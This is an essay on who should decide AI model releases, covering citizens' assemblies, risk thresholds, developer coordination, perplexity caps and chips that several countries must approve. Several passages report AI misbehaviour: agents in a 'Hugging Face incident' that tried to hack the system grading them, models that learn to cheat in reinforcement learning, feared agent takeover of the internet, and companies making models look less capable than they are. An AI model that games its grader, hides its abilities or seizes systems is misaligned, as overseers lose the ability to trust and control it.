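A company can be at different levels for different decisions, so a level means little unless one knows which decision it refers to. For example, a company could reach Level 3 by letting the public choose its chatbot's name.

A higher level isn't always better. A company that has bound itself to the participants' decision must carry it out even if they were badly informed or manipulated into making a bad one. Ovadya and colleagues would therefore also examine the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. They put Meta's Oversight Board at Level 4 for its rulings on single posts and Level 1 for its advice on policy, but the Board wasn't designed to represent the public, so its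 level alone isn't enough to assess it.

### What companies have tried

Several developers have asked the public how AI should behave. None of the trials in the table let participants decide whether to release a model, and all belong at Level 1 or lower.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | Ten outside teams, which OpenAI chose from nearly 1,000 applicants and which recruited their own participants | Tested ways of collecting public views | Set up a team to continue the research |
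| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative but screened for some familiarity with AI | Proposed principles for a model and voted on them | Trained a research model on the results, and later used one principle in a public model |
| Meta, Community Forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | About 1,500 people from six countries, in representative samples | Read briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups | Treated the results as advice on products and policy |
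| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Ranked possible answers to sensitive requests | Adopted some changes to its rules and put off or rejected others |
| Anthropic, user interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Described their uses of AI and their hopes for it | Wrote its next constitution without a public process |

Anthropic's 2023 trial is the best evidence that public input can improve a model. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a constitution, a document of principles that a developer uses in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the company's own version. The model trained on the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas, but it was a small research model. The principle that reached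 a public model was about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic was unlikely to have resisted. In January 2026 a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution, with comments from outside experts and from the model itself.

In a 2025 trial, OpenAI compared people's judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests. An AI system then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this system, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.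 OpenAI did not allow political material tailored to particular audiences, partly because it feared mass manipulation. That may well be the right decision, since participants had judged single answers without considering their effect on millions of people. But OpenAI's staff made the decision, and they didn't ask participants to check the final changes.

Meta's forums gave people more time to think, with briefings and discussion. Siu (2025) reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that participants accepted many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. Siu's Stanford laboratory, which ran the forums with Meta, then announced a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cohere. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to choose only convenient questions, though the companies still decide what to do with the answers.

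### Collective control of AI

If the public is asked for advice only on a finished product, it has no say in most of the decisions that shaped it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes "collective control", in which groups help make decisions at each stage of development. They would first help decide whether to build or deploy an AI system for a given purpose at all, and later which data to collect, how to label them, what kind of model to build and what to train it to do.

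The paper treats each stage of a model's development and release as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Different stages need different voting rules. Suppose 60% of participants want a model's training data to be in English and 40% want it in Swahili. Majority rule would make all of it English, while a rule that divides the data in proportion to the votes would make 40% of it Swahili. Proportional division is the obvious choice here, but it can't work for a decision that can't be split, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

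Bachmann and colleagues don't propose institutions to carry this out. They leave open who should vote and how much each group's vote should count, but suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle those questions. Because most people can't judge a choice of model design, Bachmann and colleagues would let the public choose the properties it wants, such as lower energy use, or let advocacy groups and regulators represent it. A company makes too many technical decisions to put each one to a vote, so the proposal is most useful for the few that outsiders would care about, especially the first.

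Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues more broadly for democratic control because AI settles political questions, such as who looks suspicious to a welfare office, while appearing merely technical. In the weaker form, a government may use AI only openly, under specific laws passed by an elected legislature, and with supervision by a body independent of the executive. The stronger form also covers private companies. Citizens would make binding decisions about which purposes AI may serve and the broad limits on its development, but they wouldn't choose training data or accuracy targets.

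### A citizens' assembly for release decisions

The stronger form of control needs an institution that can handle a difficult subject. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, is a useful precedent. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes how 150 people, drawn by lot to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes, education and regions, met for seven sessions over several months. With help from lawyers and scientists, they produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. The members could evidently handle a technical subject, but they were not asked to judge the safety of a particular power station.

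A forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, similarly argues that assemblies are well suited to setting acceptable risk in advance and reviewing afterwards whether institutions kept within it, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or running an emergency response. Those tasks require speed, specialist skill and information that could be dangerous to share. The following design divides the work in this way.

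| Step | Who decides | What they may see | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the questions | The law sets the main one; a committee of nine adds others | Public submissions | 1 month |
| Set acceptable risk | 150 citizens drawn by lot | Public evidence and safe summaries | 2 months to recruit them, 4 to deliberate |
| Adopt the standard | The legislature, by letting it stand or changing it | The assembly's report | 2 months |
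| Judge a model | An independent technical panel | Everything the developer has | 30 days |
| Hear an exception | 15 former assembly members | A sealed summary, and the full evidence if they ask for it | 10 days |

Five members of the agenda committee would be drawn by lot from the previous assembly (or, for the first assembly, from the electoral roll), and the parties in the legislature would choose four. Developers could suggest questions but would have no seat on the committee. The assembly could add a question of its own by majority vote.

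The assembly would decide how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one, and the technical panel would estimate the chance that a model is unsafe. Suppose the assembly chooses 10 times worse for access by a few vetted partners, 100 times for sale to the public and 1,000 times for open weights. The panel could then approve a model only if it put that chance below about 9% for partners, 1% for the public and 0.1% for open weights. Members will disagree about the numbers, so each could write one down for each kind of release, and the assembly could use the median. At least half the members would then oppose any increase, and at least half would oppose any decrease. A member who wrote down a billion would have no more effect than one who wrote down a number slightly above the median.

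The assembly should also set a limit on the combined risk from all models. British safety regulators consider the risk at an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If 30 AI models each carried a 1 in 5,000 risk, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 0.6% a year and 6% over a decade. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk that precisely, so for now a combined limit would mainly make the technical panel stricter as the number of models grows.

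Suppose a new model is very good at hacking. The technical panel puts the chance that it is unsafe at 3%, so the developer may give it to vetted partners but not sell it to the public. A month later, criminals attack hospitals across the country, and the developer wants to give the model to 2,000 hospitals, far more than the rules for partners allow. The standing panel could permit this for 60 days. It could never permit open weights as an exception, because nobody could undo the release.

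The standing panel should apply the assembly's standard but not change it, because 15 people are too few to represent a country. If 60% of the public would want a strict limit after hearing the evidence, a random group of 150 would have a majority against it less than 1% of the time, compared with 21% of the time for a group of 15.

Members of the standing panel would need security clearance to read about an unpatched flaw, and a government could deny clearance to people it expected to be difficult. A judge should therefore review every refusal, and organisers should draw twice as many people as they need. The assembly does not need secret information, because it decides how much risk is acceptable, not how much a particular model poses.

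### Whether citizens know enough, soon enough

Ter-Minassian sets out the case for leaving AI to experts, drawing on the French physicist Étienne Klein. Scientists establish facts by testing them, not by voting, and they rightly give more weight to people who know the subject. That is a good reason not to ask citizens whether a model can design a virus, but a virologist has no special authority on how many people it is worth putting at risk to speed up the search for new medicines.

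In practice, experts can influence the answer to the second question through their answers to the first. Some members of the French convention felt that experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with their priorities. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests adversarial questioning, in which experts have to defend their claims, and warns that a body without competing experts may be captured by the ones it has. An assembly on AI should therefore hear from people who think the danger is small and people who think it is enormous.

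The design would add at most 30 days to a release, or 40 with an exception, because the assembly finishes its work beforehand. But the first standard would take nine months, and a developer that releases a major model every 110 days could release two in that time, so a regulator would have to set a temporary standard. Nine months isn't especially slow for such a body. The European Union's latest citizens' panel, on democratic resilience, brought together about 150 people and finished in November 2026 after three months of discussion, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026).

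The greater danger is that the standard goes out of date. If a new assembly met every two years, each standard would have to cover six or seven releases by the same developer, any of which could have an ability nobody had foreseen. The technical panel should be able to recall the assembly early. Until it meets, officials would have to act within limits the assembly had already set for emergencies, such as how long they may suspend a model.

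### Who steers the citizens

An organiser can influence an assembly by choosing the question, the first speaker or the person who writes the summary. Outsiders will also try to influence it. Activists lobbied members of the French convention near its venue, and an AI company with billions of dollars at stake could afford to do much more. Organisers could keep members' names private until the assembly ends, and require members and companies to report any contact. They should also publish the briefing papers early enough for critics to object.

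Using AI to run a public consultation could also distort the results. Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation through AI companies' own chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so fast. Slower online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would correct the first draft it produced. She acknowledges that the chatbots aren't neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 models' answers with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's and reduced the variety of moral views. If such a model summarised a million comments, it might leave out unusual opinions. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the comments, so that others can summarise them with different tools, and by having assembly members write their own conclusions.

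Some people would let AI systems imitate citizens, which is cheap and takes minutes. An essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticises such simulations for replacing real participation. Simulations might help predict what an assembly would find confusing, but a simulated person can't exercise a real person's right to a say or consent on their behalf.

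### One country's citizens and everyone else

A model that an American company releases can harm people in Kenya, who would have no place in an American assembly. This is a defect of national assemblies, though the company's executives don't represent Kenyans either. A national assembly could at least hear foreign witnesses and give harm to foreigners the same weight as harm to its own citizens.

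Others want a worldwide body. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that such an assembly could bring in voices missing from the debate. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose that a global assembly independent of companies and governments set the pace of development.

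A global assembly would have a better claim than a national one to speak for everyone affected, but less power. If it had 150 members chosen in proportion to each country's population, about six would be American, and the US government would be unlikely to let the other 144 decide what American companies may release. For some time, then, a global assembly could probably only advise, while national assemblies could bind the companies under their countries' jurisdiction.

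### Consultation as public relations

A company may consult the public mainly to look responsible. In a speech reported in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz asked whether a process can ever be real oversight if the organisation it is meant to govern runs it. She said that AI companies keep control of the agenda, treat the results as advice and sometimes exclude people who know little about AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that orderly discussion can hide disagreement, because a group under pressure to reach consensus may leave out people who don't fit.

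Governments can also promise the public more influence than they give it. President Emmanuel Macron promised to put the French climate convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to adopt them directly. His government then weakened several of the main proposals in its 2021 climate law. The convention was still useful, but its members had reason to feel misled.

The best protection is to settle what will happen to the result before anyone knows it. In the design above, the standard takes effect after two months unless the legislature changes it, so officials can't block it by doing nothing. Cohen and Suzor also want the public to be able to challenge decisions from outside any official process. For that, people need the means to organise, institutions separate from the decision-maker, and independent sources of information. For example, a patients' group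 should be able to go to court if it thinks the technical panel has misapplied the standard.

A company that isn't ready to give up any power can still run a useful consultation if it calls the exercise research and replies publicly to every recommendation. Meta replies this way to the Oversight Board's advice.

### The case for elected legislatures

Some people think existing legislatures are the right bodies to make these decisions. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2023 that more public participation in AI would be expensive and the wrong remedy, and that it would be better to make existing government more democratic. Unlike legislators, people drawn by lot can't be voted out for a bad decision. A legislature can also weigh AI safety against schools and defence, which an assembly with one subject never has to do. And ordinary lawmaking can work for AI. Brazil's Senate passed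 a broad AI bill in December 2024 after public hearings and 85 amendments, without a citizens' panel.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that legislation is necessary but insufficient. They argue that companies know more about their models and can act faster than legislatures, that AI crosses borders, and that some politicians want to concentrate power themselves. But executives may want to concentrate power too, which is a reason not to let companies replace the legislature. In the United States, the more immediate problem is that Congress has passed none of the main bills on dangerous models, and voters who care about model releases must weigh that issue against all others when they choose a candidate.

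An assembly is easier to defend if it works for the legislature. Parliament would create it by law, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests for such bodies, and limit its task so that it didn't become a rival. Politicians could also take part. They held a third of the seats in the Irish convention that recommended same-sex marriage, so some members of parliament already understood the proposal when it reached them. The design above is at Level 2, with the legislature rather than a company holding the veto. In the United States, a federal agency would probably have to issue the standard formally, because courts might not let private citizens make binding rules. Congress would then need to pass a law to change the standard.

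The legislature should keep the power to change the assembly's standard, since the assembly's 150 members are unelected and can make a serious mistake. But it should have to do so by a recorded vote, so that voters know who decided to accept more risk than the assembly would.

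## Several developers and several countries

A legislature that adopts such a standard can bind only the developers under its jurisdiction, and a company's board can bind only that company. If one developer carefully reviews a model that can break into hospital computers and decides not to release it, another may release a similar model a few months later. The review then delays the ability's release and changes who releases it, but doesn't prevent it. The unilateralist's curse arises even among people with purely good motives, and developers also have a commercial motive to release, because they lose customers by waiting.

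### How much time one refusal buys

A refusal causes a delay that lasts only until other developers catch up. If the best open-weight model were about six months behind the best closed one, the delay would be about six months.

If a leading developer refuses to release a model with a new hacking ability, criminals may be able to download something similar about half a year later. Rival companies may sell access sooner, though they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Half a year is useful, since it is about twice the 90 days that software makers often get to fix a flaw. The delay could be longer, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which they cannot do if the stronger model is unreleased. It could be shorter if open-weight models are closer to the leading models in hacking than in other skills.

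### Two developers with the same model

Developers could gain much more time if they all held back, but each would have to trust the others. Suppose developers A and B have built similar models that are very good at hacking. Each decides whether to hold its model back or release it without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting its profits and its share of any harm.

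| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 for each | 0 for A, 3 for B |
| **A releases** | 3 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to release a model or hold it back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from releasing, so A should hold back only if p is more than two-thirds. B faces the same choice, so both may release even though each would do better if both held back.

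Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose there are five developers, each is independently 90% likely to hold back, and a release by any one of them would make the others' restraint pointless. Each developer then has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance that the other four will all hold back, which is too low to rely on.

With verification, a company loses less if it trusts a rival that turns out to be unreliable. If evaluators inside each company warned its rival as soon as the company prepared a release, A could hold back and still follow quickly if B moved. If this raises A's payoff from 0 to 1 when B releases first, A should hold back when p is more than one-half.

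Without verification, a fine of more than 2 for releasing would make holding back the better choice whatever B did. With the evaluators in place, a fine of slightly more than 1 would be enough. If officials caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be twice as large.

This assumes that a developer prefers joint restraint to releasing alone. If releasing alone is worth 5, because the first company to sell the ability wins most of the market, A should release even when it is certain that B will hold back. The evaluators' warnings would then make no difference unless release carried a penalty. Executives often say they would slow down if others did, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it.

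### Amodei's plan and the September accord

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that developers slow down together. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. First, each company would have evaluators inside it so that its promises could be verified. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

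Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. If every developer halves its speed, a rival three months behind the leader ends up six months behind, whereas the rival catches up if they all stop at the same ceiling. A limit on speed therefore suits the leader better, and Amodei himself argues that coordination would let developers work on safety without giving up commercial advantage.

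On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk. Their companies were to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and assign a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to other systems.

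Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the accord has no legal force, though the accord's text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to have about ten people oversee it. Senate talks on a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models had stalled by the day of the signing.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The reported terms give them little means of doing so. An auditor who reports to OpenAI's board tells Anthropic nothing, and no company promised to delay a model if the others did. In the example above, A would have hardly any more reason to trust B. No Chinese developer signed the accord. It could still do some good, because a company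 that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might be sued for misleading its investors.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November came closer to an agreement to hold back. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

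OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a language model is when it predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers can measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and they usually report its logarithm, called loss.

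Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on code it had kept out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). By the time the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), the company's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

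On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, because developers can game it and because it misses much of what makes a model capable, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used. A cap on pretraining would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". During reinforcement learning, models may learn to cheat for a higher score. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system grading them.

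Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that text zero probability. That trick would be obvious, but a company could find subtler ways to make its model look worse than it was. Auditors would have to read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities.

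A cap would not stop companies from discovering better training methods. If they stored up these methods, a company that broke the agreement or someone who stole them could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit research on such methods, but they still favour the cap because it would gain some time and developers could improve it later.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much the cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, a year under the cap would still bring about six months of progress. Ivanov warns that closed models may behave differently, especially once companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

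Perplexity would work better alongside other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and asks for legislation with speed limits and embedded evaluators, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

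### Competition law

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a delay without a government's help. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. A good motive may not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

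Cases against carmakers show why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back technology. In 1969 the large American manufacturers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those delays harmed the public, whereas delaying a dangerous AI model might protect it, but an agreement to delay the model would also keep a new product from customers.

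An American government that wanted to authorise a delay would have several options:

- The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular agreement. Customers, competitors and state governments could still sue.
- Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so an agreement to prevent cyberattacks might qualify.
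- Congress can exempt a defined kind of agreement, or simply require every developer to wait. If the law imposes the delay, the companies don't need to agree on anything. They may also lobby for such a law together.

Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or set a limit that only newcomers would struggle to satisfy. An exemption should cover only safeguards and delays for models above a published danger threshold, and it should expire after a year unless officials renew it. An official should attend the meetings and keep a record. Developers hardly need an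 exemption to tell each other how to stop a model from escaping a test, since sharing that information doesn't keep any product off the market.

### Chips that need several countries' approval

A delay that bound only American developers would not apply to Chinese ones. Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help one government learn of an accident in the other country, but it doesn't require either government to stop anything.

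*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way for countries to share control over the computing power that frontier models need. Each AI chip would contain a second processor, sealed against tampering, that could prove how the chip had been used and block anything that broke agreed rules. Governments could each sign an update to the rules with a secret digital key, and the chip would accept the update only if it had enough valid signatures.

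Countries would first have to trust the chips. Two rival blocs could each make one of each chip's two security processors, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching someone who had slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. Inspection would therefore work fairly well against a large secret training run, but much less well against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip may be enough.

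Aarne and Petrie consider two approval rules, unanimity and a supermajority. Suppose seven states hold keys, and each is 90% likely to approve a sensible change, independently of the others. If every state has a veto, the change passes 48% of the time. If any five signatures are enough (a k-of-n rule), it passes 97% of the time. But five allied states could then also pass a change that crippled the other two states' chips.

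The distribution of keys could reduce that danger. For example, the United States and two allies could hold three keys, China and two partners another three, and a neutral state the seventh. If five signatures were required, neither bloc could pass anything without at least one signature from the other. A single state could no longer block a change, but a united bloc could. China and the United States would each have to trust their partners to resist pressure from the other.

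States also need to decide what happens when they can't agree. Aarne and Petrie propose that updates expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. If seven states each had an independent 95% chance of renewing the rules every year, approval would lapse in 30% of years if every state had a veto, but in 0.4% if five signatures were enough.

| If approval lapses | Who might refuse to renew | Main danger |
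|---|---|---|
| The chips stop working | A state that depends on them less than its rivals do | A dispute shuts down hospitals' and defenders' AI |
| The last rules stay in force | A state that likes those rules | The rules fall behind new training methods |
| The chips return to baseline rules | A state that prefers the baseline | The baseline also goes out of date |

The baseline is the safest of these if it lets approved models keep running, bans the largest new training runs and prevents states from switching off each other's chips. Every major state would have to find it tolerable but worse than a renewed agreement, because a state that preferred the baseline could get it by refusing to sign.

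Major states might still reject any such arrangement. If every party had a veto, a rival could block changes to the rules. Under a k-of-n rule, which requires only a set number of the parties to agree, a state could be outvoted on chips that its companies and armed forces relied on. States may also fear hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

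Similar disagreements helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United States wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishments for violations, but the Soviet Union objected because it expected to be outvoted. The United States also wanted to keep its atomic bombs until the controls were working. Countries might more readily accept chips that only prove what they have been used for, without letting other governments restrict their use. Governments could then verify compliance but would need another way to punish violations.

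### Rivalry as a check

Some people see competition between developers as a check in itself, because it stops any one of them from gaining decisive power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposes common limits, says competition helps "prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* similarly describes a safer future as one where power is broadly distributed. Forethought's work on coups supports part of this view, since a plotter with exclusive access to advanced AI is more dangerous than one whose opponents also have it.

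Competition can also remove a check. When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without its two restrictions, the department reached an agreement with OpenAI the same night. This limited Anthropic's power over the armed forces but also made its refusal less effective. And however evenly matched rivals are, they can't take back a dangerous model once someone has published its weights.

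The best number of developers depends on whether the greater danger is an accident or a developer using its power to dominate everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster by accident. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a developer dominating everyone else is 10% if there is only one developer and 1% in total if there are five. The total risk is then 11.8% with one developer and 10.5% with five, so a small change in these guesses could reverse which is safer. If common limits cut each developer's accident risk to 0.5%, the total with five developers falls to 3.5%.

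Several developers can follow common limits without merging or sharing their models. A ceiling on capability could make rivalry a better check, because weaker developers could catch up with the leader. But a company that secretly exceeded the ceiling could gain a decisive lead while its rivals complied. Without inspectors inside every company, a ceiling might concentrate power more than competition without one would.
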